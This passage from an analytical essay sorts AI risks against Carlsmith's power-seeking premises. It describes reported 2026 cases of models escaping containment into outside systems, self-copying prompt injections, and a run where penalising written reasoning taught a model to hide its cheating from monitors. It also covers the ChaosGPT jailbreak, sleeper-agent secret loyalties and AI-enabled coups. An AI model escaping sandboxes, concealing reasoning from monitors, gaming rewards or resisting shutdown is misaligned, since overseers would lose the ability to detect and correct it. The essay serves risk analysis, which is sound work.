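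On this reading, escaped systems fall under premise 4, not under the extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for neighbouring cases. The model in the AISI test of July 2026 was also at least partly deployed, because it acted on real people over the internet.

### Three kinds of accident

The clearest example of an accident in AI development comes from OpenAI, where researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Training makes a system more likely to produce text that scores highly, so the reversed sign pushed it towards the text it should have avoided most. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the system produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it.

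This bug led the system to competently pursue an objective that its designers had given it by mistake, so its behaviour was misaligned in Carlsmith's sense rather than simply broken. However, the system was far too weak to satisfy premise 1, and it sought no power. The accident itself was neither a contributing cause nor a separate route to catastrophe.

The same mistake in an APS system would be more serious, but a complete reversal might be easy to notice, since no company would sell an assistant that wrote only abuse. A partial reversal is more worrying. Suppose developers want a system to be helpful, h, and not to resist shutdown, s. They intend the first formula below and accidentally use the second:

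Intended reward: h − 0.1s

Actual reward: h + 0.1s

The resulting system would still be helpful most of the time, so it could easily look fit to deploy. It would also have learned that resisting shutdown is slightly worthwhile. A mistake like this could lead to the failures in premise 4. If the reversed term instead concerned chlorine levels in a city's water, the system could poison people without seeking power. That would be a separate route to catastrophe if enough cities used the system.

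Leaks work differently because the AI system need not do anything. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. More people can then run the model without its safeguards, which makes premise 4 more likely. If the model starts to seek power, no single company can switch it off, so premise 5 becomes more likely too. If the model is obedient, what thieves might do with it counts as malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies may eventually need security as good as that of the best government agencies, because foreign states may be among the thieves.

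Hazardous research is the hardest case to classify. Researchers may train a system to be dangerous so that they can study it, much as virologists sometimes make a virus more infectious, and it may turn out more dangerous than they expected. If they deliberately train a model to seek power and it escapes, premise 4 still covers the escape. The premise excludes intended power-seeking, but the researchers intended only an experiment in a closed environment. They didn't intend the model to take over anyone's computers.

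A recent example involves prompt injections, hidden instructions that hijack an AI system when it reads them. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, describes OpenAI's research on prompt injections that copy themselves. An infected agent includes the instructions in what it writes, and other agents that read the text may pass them on, as a computer worm spreads between machines. OpenAI created these instructions in simulations by having AI systems attack one another, and it saw no effect outside the simulations.

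| Accident | Which premises does it raise? | Could it cause a catastrophe with premise 4 false? |
|---|---|---|
| The reversed reward as it happened | None | No |
| A partly reversed reward in an APS system | 4 | Yes, if the system ran something dangerous |
| A leak or theft of weights | 4 and 5 | Yes, through malicious use |
| Escape of a model trained to seek power | 4 and 5 | No |
| Escape of self-copying instructions | Possibly 4 and 5 | Yes, if they disrupted vital systems |

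The two "possible" routes through self-copying instructions depend on what the infected agents control. An agent that answers customer questions can do little damage, but thousands of agents that manage hospitals and power stations could do a great deal.

### Escapes in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced so the models could show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

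This incident was unintentional deployment as Carlsmith describes it. The models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers, which also fits the idea of power-seeking, although the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. It was also an accident of hazardous research, since the company had made the models more dangerous in order to measure the danger.

OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, or training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, under a new rule, staff must pause the run if they can't show within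 30 minutes that an alert is false.

A second escape followed on 20 September. An agent assigned to find information had used its built-in search tool and had tried but failed to reach ordinary search engines. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报 reported that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered this escape less serious than the earlier one.

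Detection worked within the limits OpenAI had announced in August, but three other safeguards failed. The network filter had a hole. The agent escaped even though training already penalised escapes of this kind. The company's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). Only the training failure concerns the model's objectives. The filter and kill switch failures are ordinary engineering faults, and they could have made a more capable model much harder to stop.

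OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the changes it made. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

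Other companies had similar accidents. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes. Faulty network settings at outside testers had let its models reach real computers, and two affected companies learned of this only when Anthropic told them. A mistake by an outside tester also let a Meta model hack into another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

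Three escapes in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If the rate stayed the same, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one more. Better network settings should lower the rate, but Perrow's point still applies, because an event that is very unlikely in any one test becomes likely when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests.

In these incidents, the companies showed some habits of a high reliability organisation. They examined old records for mistakes, published embarrassing results and stopped valuable work. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. This should make premise 5 somewhat less likely than if companies hid their failures. But OpenAI's second escape came only weeks after a pause meant to strengthen its defences, which is a reason to think premise 4 more likely.

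On 28 September OpenAI argued that any company should produce written safety documentation before continuing an advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those regulators expect for nuclear power. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly asked that companies be required to show that training would be safe before starting it. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability may bring surprises.

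### An accident that hid its own effects

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning.

The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

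Someone who monitored only the model's written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If we treat the 26 percent as a rise in the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about level, so the penalty was probably the cause.

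Training rewarded the model for staying silent about its cheating, so it did this more often, though it may not have planned to deceive anyone. A company that made the same mistake with a power-seeking APS system could train away the evidence of the system's plans and then release it in good faith. The accident therefore makes premise 4 more likely, and also premise 5 if people use the same monitoring after release. It has no obvious way to cause a catastrophe except by concealing another fault, so it counts as absorbed.

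Other companies also rely on written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company knew models might learn to hide their intentions and had designed its training to make this less likely. Google found its mistake and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A company with a weaker safety culture might have treated the 61 percent fall as a success.

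### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything in these accounts comes from the companies that had the accidents. They decide which incidents to publish, and a company with a poor safety culture would presumably publish fewer. Comparing companies by the number of accidents they disclose could therefore make the most honest one look the most dangerous.

Outsiders can check whether companies keep some of their promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it had promised to describe a model's abilities and limits. Google replied that the model had been tested before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a much fuller account of that later model, including loss of control and the results of external testing. Public documentation has improved, but it does not show how managers treat someone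 who asks for a delay.

Cheng noticed in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of its most important safety goals had no goal for alignment. This is a fair criticism of the roadmap but weak evidence about the company's work, since Anthropic researches alignment and publishes the results. METR's assessment of Anthropic that month measured the speed of AI progress, not safety culture.

Companies could easily publish some useful measures. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists work mainly on reducing safety risks, and that an internal audit team report directly to the board. An outside assessor could check both and count how often the risk officer delayed a release. A company could still engage in "safetywashing" by relabeling ordinary product research as safety work.

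### Is this really a separate source?

Hendrycks and colleagues use historical disasters to show that accidents happen without pressure from competitors. They note that the space race had largely faded when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and that the Soviet state ran Chernobyl without international competition.

NASA had reasons to hurry before the Challenger accident other than a race with the Soviet Union. It wanted to fly 24 shuttle missions a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the company that made the shuttle's boosters had first advised against the launch, but that its managers then overruled their engineers to accommodate NASA, a major customer. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame a culture that put the pace of launches before safety.

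At Chernobyl, an electricity controller in Kyiv delayed the fatal test for about nine hours because the grid needed the power. A night shift that had not prepared for the test then had to run it. The pressure came from outside the plant, but not from a competitor. A third example, the 1979 release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, is harder to defend as an accident without competitive pressure. The facility was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which existed because of an arms race.

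These cases suggest that organisations can have terrible accidents even without a close rival. But many of those accidents involve pressure of some kind, so the race and organisational risks overlap.

Another of their examples is weaker still. Relying on Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, they report as fact that the US Air Force once set the codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. But the headline of the *Foreign Policy* article they cite is the Air Force's denial. Blair may have been right, but a disputed recollection is poor evidence about safety culture.

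Hendrycks's later paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), omits this category and groups the dangers under competition between states, terrorism and loss of control. It discusses the theft of model weights as part of keeping AI away from terrorists. The omission may reflect the paper's focus on national security, since Hendrycks's textbook keeps all four sources.

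Most accidents fit the shorter list. A leaked model can end up with terrorists, and an escaped one can lead to loss of control. But if a system poisons a water supply because of a reversed sign, that is not terrorism or war, and it is not loss of control if the system would shut down as soon as anyone asked. Such an accident has no obvious place on the shorter list or among the six premises.

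## Where does malicious use fit?

In malicious use, someone uses AI to cause harm intentionally, unlike in accidents, which people try to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 it released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A similar group with AI might kill far more people.

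Most malicious use is a separate route to catastrophe, because the AI system only does what its user wants. Cases in which a person tells a system to take power are harder to place, because the system then does seek power, but somebody intended it to.

### A terrorist's assistant

Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, then releases the pathogen and kills millions of people. This meets two clauses of premise 4, since somebody deployed the system and the damage would far exceed a trillion dollars, but it fails most of the other clauses. The system doesn't have to be APS, because a program that designs pathogens and makes no plans of its own would be enough. The system also doesn't try to gain power. If the group built the system, its objectives are the ones its designers wanted.

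The objectives are harder to judge when the group tricks a commercial model into helping. The company intended the model to refuse, so the help is unintended. If a model assists with mass murder because a user worded the request cleverly, its objectives are arguably flawed, which would make its behaviour misaligned. But answering a question is not an attempt to gain or keep power, so premise 4 can still be false, and bioterrorism is a separate route to catastrophe whether or not the model is misaligned.

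In 2022, researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. This was much the same change as the reversed reward in OpenAI's accident, but the researchers made it on purpose, so the system was not misaligned. Their list was still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make the substances and some of the predictions were probably wrong.

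### More people who could attempt it

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. They report that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. At that rate, synthesis would be 256 times cheaper after ten years. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one. If AI assistants multiplied that number by a hundred, the risk would rise about a hundredfold.

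This is too simple, because the newcomers would differ from the experts. Suppose each of the 30,000 experts has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of starting such a pandemic, a figure invented for illustration. The total risk is then about 0.3 percent per year. With 3 million equally dangerous people, it would be about 26 percent. If each newcomer is only a tenth as likely to succeed, because an AI assistant can't replace years of laboratory experience, the total is about 3 percent, still roughly ten times the original risk. But a larger share of the newcomers might want to kill, since a trained biologist has a career to lose.

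Once a contagious pathogen is loose, defenders have little time. Within 100 days of scientists detecting the omicron variant of Covid-19, about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught it. Stopping an attack before the release is therefore much better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest removing biological data from the training of general-purpose models and checking who customers are before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. They also recommend monitoring wastewater so that health authorities notice an outbreak sooner.

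In the paper's illustrative story, an extremist group tries for years to engineer a virus and fails for lack of expertise. It succeeds only after a company's biology model leaks, so better security at that company might have prevented the attack. The story and the evidence behind it date from 2023, when models were much weaker. They support the claim that an attack could happen this way, but are a poor guide to how likely one is now.

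### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent, and it changed quickly. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The rise had apparently begun weeks before the announcement, so a month without official reports of more attacks is weak evidence that attackers are not using a new tool.

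The attackers used software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Its developers had built it to help organisations test their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. As Martin reports, the agency does not think AI is making established security practices obsolete, but organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

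Controls on commercial models probably help too. Criminals who buy from illegal resellers presumably do so partly because AI companies would otherwise identify or block them. But nobody can withdraw an open model that attackers have already downloaded. Companies also see only part of the problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a report in which Anthropic found that state-sponsored attackers had turned its coding tool into an autonomous attack platform. The firm cautions that Anthropic can monitor only its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid that monitoring.

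Defenders are using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A power-seeking AI could have exploited the same weaknesses, so this work also makes premise 5 less likely. Dave Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expects AI to favour attackers, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if the two sides had comparable tools, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or help from an insider.

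None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe. An attack that shut down a continent's power, water and hospitals for weeks could be one, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. But AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Many criminals want money, which would be of little use to them in a collapsed society. The greater danger comes from a state at war or a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

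A catastrophic cyberattack would be a separate route. The agents would gain a form of power by taking over other people's computers, but they would do so on their operators' orders.

### An agent told to seize power

In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT. It was instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. It posed little danger because it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers or spread.

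A capable version would be a power-seeking AI by any ordinary standard, but it would not satisfy premise 4 if its designers intended it to seek power. Carlsmith illustrates this with Bob, an imaginary agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and builds Fred, which has the same aim. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximise paperclips in every physically possible situation. In some of those situations its efforts would backfire and leave fewer paperclips, or kill Bob, but Fred would still be aligned because nothing would be wrong with its objectives.

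Alignment in this sense does not make a system safe for anyone else. If Bob wanted everybody dead, a fully aligned Fred would try to kill everybody, including Bob. The table compares a terrorist's AI assistant with an agent that seizes power, before and after the agent turns on its maker.

| Clause of premise 4 | Assistant that helps design a pathogen | Agent that seizes power as ordered | The same agent after it turns on its maker |
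|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Seeks power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unintended | Not by its user | No | Yes |
| Because of problems with its objectives | Usually not | No | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several kinds of people who might release such an agent. They note that psychopaths and sociopaths make up about 3 percent of the population. They also quote well-known AI scientists who welcome the idea that AI will succeed humanity, such as Richard Sutton, who calls that succession inevitable. These examples exaggerate the number of likely culprits, because most psychopaths never try to kill strangers, and a scientist can expect AI to succeed humanity without wanting to release a dangerous agent. But one person might be enough, so the risk grows as capable agents become easier to obtain.

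### Whose intentions count?

Carlsmith defines misalignment by the designers' intentions, but a system can have more than one designer. OpenAI designed GPT-4 and did not want it to pursue global dominance, but the people behind ChaosGPT used GPT-4 to build an agent and told it to pursue that goal.

If only OpenAI's intentions counted, a capable ChaosGPT could satisfy premise 4, because its instructions would be inputs that led a deployed system to seek power in ways OpenAI never intended. The same would be true if a general tricked a commercial model into helping with a coup and the model then gave him control of the country. That would be odd, because Carlsmith explicitly sets aside scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people.

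It makes more sense to judge by the intentions of whoever gave the system the goal it is pursuing. A user who gets past a model's safeguards and orders it to seize power has given it that goal. A thief who steals a model's weights and retrains it to take over computers has also given it its goal. By the same rule, the break-ins in autumn 2026 count as malicious use, even though the developers of the attack software intended it for testing.

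Now suppose the thief uses the stolen model to write ordinary software, and the model starts taking over computers to finish the task. Neither the company nor the thief wanted this, so premise 4 covers the behaviour whichever of them we treat as the designer.

This rule is only for sorting risks. It doesn't excuse a company for selling a model that will obey such orders, and Hendrycks and colleagues would hold developers legally liable for harm they could have prevented with more care.

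### When the agent turns on its maker

Anyone who orders an AI system to seize power takes a large risk. To succeed, the system needs money, computers, perhaps weapons, and the freedom to act without approval. If its objectives are flawed, it can use all of these to keep the power for itself. Once it defies its maker to do this, its power-seeking is unintended and premise 4 applies. If it goes on to disempower everyone, premises 5 and 6 apply too.

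Malicious use of this kind therefore makes premise 4 more likely, besides being a separate route to catastrophe. A group that builds such an agent in secret can't easily ask outsiders to test it. It may also have removed the safeguards that would have protected its own members.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone uses an AI agent to take over the world by 2070, and that in a quarter of those cases the agent keeps the power. (Both figures are invented.) The cases where a person ends up in control add 1.5 percentage points to the total risk of a takeover. The other 0.5 points fall under Carlsmith's premises, and his estimate may already include them.

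A maker might also want an agent that nobody could stop. If the agent then refused its maker's orders to stop, it would be behaving as designed, like Fred, and premise 4 could still be false. For everyone else, the situation would be the same as if the agent had escaped. How we classify this case matters less than counting it only once, as with developers who foresee power-seeking and deploy anyway.

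### A few people in charge

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about misuse by rulers as well as terrorists, and measures that keep AI away from terrorists can make misuse by rulers easier. To prevent terrorism, a government might introduce intense surveillance and allow only a trusted minority to use powerful AI, and that minority might never give up control. Dictators have needed millions of officials to watch and manage the population, and AI could do that work. Some regimes have fallen when their leader died, but an AI system that ran the state could keep the regime in power.

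Suppose a hundred people used obedient AI to rule the world permanently. They would disempower more than 99.99999 percent of humanity, which surely counts as "roughly all". Premise 5 would still be false as written, because it refers to the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4, and these AI systems would be doing what their owners wanted. The power would belong to people. Carlsmith also counts nations and corporations as human actors, though he notes that this doesn't make them harmless.

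In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a small group could use AI to seize a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. In their view, these coups are about as serious a danger as AI takeover but have received much less attention.

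A ruler today depends on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can resign and workers can strike. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer need their cooperation. After a coup, he could also replace the supporters who had helped him.

Plotters could also gain an advantage by keeping the most capable AI for themselves. The head of a leading project might have millions of copies of a system better than any human expert at planning, designing weapons and hacking. These copies could build a private arsenal or take over the army's robots. The plotters might not need to control most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in.

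### Secret loyalties

The mechanism closest to Carlsmith's argument is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the public or its owner but works for one person. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do a company's AI research to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successor, and so on, until an army deployed one of these models. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

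Open loyalty and exclusive access are clearly separate routes, because the systems do what their controllers want. A secretly loyal system is harder to classify. It deceives its testers, waits until it is in use and then takes power against the wishes of the army that deployed it. If one person ended up ruling everyone, premises 4 and 5 could both be true, judged by what the army or the project's honest engineers intended. But that person gave the system its goal and got what he wanted, so under the rule proposed above this is malicious use and a separate route.

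The loyalty might not survive so many generations of models. If each one has a 95 percent chance of passing it on correctly (an invented figure), the chance that it lasts for ten generations is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

In the other 40 percent of cases, the loyalty might simply disappear, or the army might deploy systems that are good at hiding a goal and seizing power but no longer serve the plotter. If such systems took power, premise 4 would apply.

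An attempted coup might also help a misaligned system more directly. Most people would oppose the plot, so the plotters can't ask many people to check the AI and have to trust it. If the AI does give them the power it has seized, that is some evidence that its developers had solved the alignment problem well enough. A successful coup might also end the race between companies in that country, though rival countries would still have reason to hurry. Coups could therefore raise or lower Carlsmith's estimate.

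Some remedies would reduce both risks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models and their training data for secret loyalties, and such audits might also find objectives that nobody intended. They also call for security that would stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. They advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

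### Disinformation

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to produce disinformation tailored to each reader and spread it through chatbots that people treat as friends. A government might offer a fact-checking system that was accurate about most subjects but gave false answers about the government's human rights abuses. People who no longer knew whom to trust might retreat into groups that believed no outside information.

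A catastrophe caused by disinformation alone is hard to describe. A false story might start a war or help a dictator stay in power, but the war or the dictator would cause the damage. An estimate of total risk should therefore include no separate figure for disinformation, just as it should include none for weak safety culture.

Disinformation mainly threatens premise 5, because people can't correct a failure until they agree that something has gone wrong. Suppose a regulator has time to investigate 100 reports of dangerous AI behaviour a year. If it receives 20, of which 10 are real, it can investigate them all. If fakes raise the total to 1,000 and the regulator can't tell them from the real reports, it will investigate only about one of the 10 real ones. A failure that would have led to a recall might then continue for months. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the loss of a shared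 reality would make it harder for humanity to discuss the risks of AI.

A power-seeking AI could use the same methods. Carlsmith lists sowing confusion, conflict and mistrust among the ways such a system might weaken the institutions that could stop it. If the system spreads lies for unintended ends, the lies are part of the power-seeking in premise 4. Lies that people have already spread leave the system with weaker opposition from the start.

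The 2023 paper contains little evidence about the size of this effect. It cites social media bots and the hundreds of thousands of people who pay for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers. People evidently become attached to chatbots, but swaying a whole country is much harder. People who see enough fakes may become harder to persuade of anything. That would make propaganda less effective, but it might also lead them to ignore a true warning about a dangerous AI system.

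## Can hazards outside the premises cause an existential catastrophe on their own?

Engineered pandemics, accidental wars, coups and dependence on AI could each cause a catastrophe without any AI seeking power. An existential catastrophe would have to be much worse, because humanity has recovered from terrible losses before. Hendrycks and colleagues put the death toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today.

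### Why Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking

Carlsmith calls power-seeking "the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior". His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows.
2. Such a system will not try to keep its power when people try to stop it.
3. So people would probably notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

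This works well for the faulty electricity grid. When town B loses power, engineers can trace the fault and take the controller offline, and it will not resist them.

But the conclusion requires more than the two premises. It also requires that people notice the harm in time, that they are able and willing to stop the system, and that stopping it ends the harm. The system's existing power must also be too small to cause an existential catastrophe, which might not be true if people had already put it in charge of nuclear weapons.

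Question 10 in the FAQ at the end of the 2023 paper is whether AI systems would need a drive for power to pose a serious risk. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they would not. People can use AI maliciously or recklessly, a system can do harm through proxy gaming or goal drift, and competition can lead people to cede power to AI systems that have not tried to seize it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the answer to question 10 is about catastrophe in general, while Carlsmith's argument is about existential catastrophe from behaviour that nobody intended. He says there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", some of them existential. The answer's main weakness is that it doesn't explain why people would fail to stop a system that was merely gaming a proxy.

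Carlsmith's argument is worth testing on terrorists and dictators too, though he did not intend it for cases where AI systems do what their users want. If people could contain every hazard outside the premises, his estimate would cover nearly all the existential risk from AI.

| Hazard | Would people notice in time? | Would they stop the AI? | Would that end the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Probably not before the release | Yes | No, the disease would keep spreading |
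| Accidental automated war | Probably not | There may be no time | No, not after the missiles have left |
| Permanent rule by a few | Yes | Not the people in charge of it | Probably |
| Dependence on AI | Probably | Only at great cost | Yes, but essential services would stop too |

### Pandemics and accidental wars

In a footnote, Carlsmith says that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more than nuclear contamination does, because they copy themselves, but they lack its agency and intelligence. Switching off an AI system that had designed a pathogen would not cure the people infected, and the pathogen may not need agency or intelligence to defeat containment. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the quarantines and lockdowns against Covid-19 caused a global recession, yet the disease still killed millions.

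Containment before a catastrophe is therefore doubtful, but some people would probably survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes his team's work on whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them too.

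A terrorist group would find it very hard to continue an attack until everyone was dead, especially as society collapsed around it. A hostile AI that could run its own factories and power supply might keep going. This supports Carlsmith's emphasis on power-seeking, because someone or something has to continue the attack for an enormous death toll to become extinction.

Automated war leaves even less time for containment. But Vermeer and his team concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team did find that making a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could leave no refuge on Earth, but like their other extinction scenarios, this could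 not happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control could easily cause extinction, because it could take as long as it liked and wouldn't need a single devastating attack. This is a good reply about AI takeover, but it doesn't show that a pandemic or an accidental war is more likely to be existential, since neither puts an enemy in control of the survivors.

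A more serious limitation is that the RAND team counted only extinction. Survivors might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a dictator might take over the ruins, and the team's number is of little use in judging how likely either outcome is. It seems reasonable to think that most pandemics and accidental wars would fall short of an existential catastrophe, but with less confidence than readers might take from the team's figures.

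### Permanent rule and dependence

A worldwide dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, and small isolated communities would offer no protection against it. The rulers' AI systems would stop if ordered to, but only the rulers could give the order, and the systems would find and defeat anyone who tried to remove the rulers. Carlsmith worries about intelligent opponents that work against the people trying to contain them. In this case, obedient AI would be such an opponent, acting on the rulers' behalf.

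Containment is more plausible before such a regime covers the world. A coup in one country leaves other governments, some with nuclear weapons, that have every reason to resist. The regime would then have to last forever. If it had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 500 years would be:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If AI reduced a regime's annual chance of collapse to 0.01 percent, the regime would have a 95 percent chance of lasting about 500 years. These figures are invented, but they show how much a regime's survival depends on whether AI can remove the usual causes of collapse, such as a disputed succession or a mutiny. If it can, permanent rule is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe that doesn't require misaligned AI.

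Dependence on AI develops slowly, so people have time to notice it, but they may not want to reverse it. When discussing the separate question of why people couldn't just shut dangerous AI down, Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems that run energy grids and hold practical knowledge that nobody else has. Many users would oppose a shutdown, much as people keep Bitcoin and illegal websites going. Some might argue that AI systems have rights, and Saudi Arabia has already granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

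But a shutdown that is impossible today can become possible later. Suppose a country would need two years to train people to run its power grid without AI. It can't switch the AI off tomorrow without a blackout, but it can start training people now and switch the AI off in two years, because the AI won't interfere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a scenario as loss of control if regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Ending a country's dependence on AI could be extremely costly for decades before it became impossible.

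Dependence on AI would become an existential catastrophe only if people never tried to reverse it, or waited until nobody was left who could teach the necessary skills. Carlsmith assumes that people want to correct the problem, so his argument does not rule this out. But each generation would have another chance to change course, and people would have more reason to try if AI-run institutions served them badly.

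### When one risk feeds another

Hendrycks and colleagues think that testing hazards one at a time misses much of the danger. Their main example, in section 6 of their paper, is an AI race that leads to poor security, then a leak, then malicious use. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Mild race | Fierce race |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model leaks | 10% | 30% |
| Someone malicious obtains it, given a leak | 50% | 50% |
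| That person causes a catastrophe, given the model | 4% | 4% |
| **Chance of a catastrophe** | **0.2%** | **0.6%** |

The fierce race triples the risk, although it changes only the first step. An estimate should count the 0.6 percent once, under malicious use, not again under the race or poor security.

A remedy can work at any step. If better security halved the chance of a leak in the fierce race, the total would fall to 0.3 percent, even if the race continued and the number of terrorists stayed the same.

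Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that hazards short of an existential catastrophe can make one more likely. Cyberattacks could start wars. An arms race could leave the world with many powerful autonomous weapons, which would make any later loss of control deadlier. They conclude that people should combine targeted measures, such as research on controlling AI, with broad ones that reduce present harms like disinformation and the concentration of power.

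The best objection is that a connection may be real but very weak, because each step in a chain multiplies the probability by a number below one. If only one catastrophe in a hundred were existential, the chain in the table would add 0.006 percentage points to existential risk even in a fierce race. Hendrycks and colleagues give no estimates of this kind, so they cannot show that a broad measure would reduce existential risk more than spending the same money on alignment. Some effects also reduce the risk. For example, a leak that did limited damage might frighten companies into better security.

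### Collapse by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives these connections a larger role. She calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

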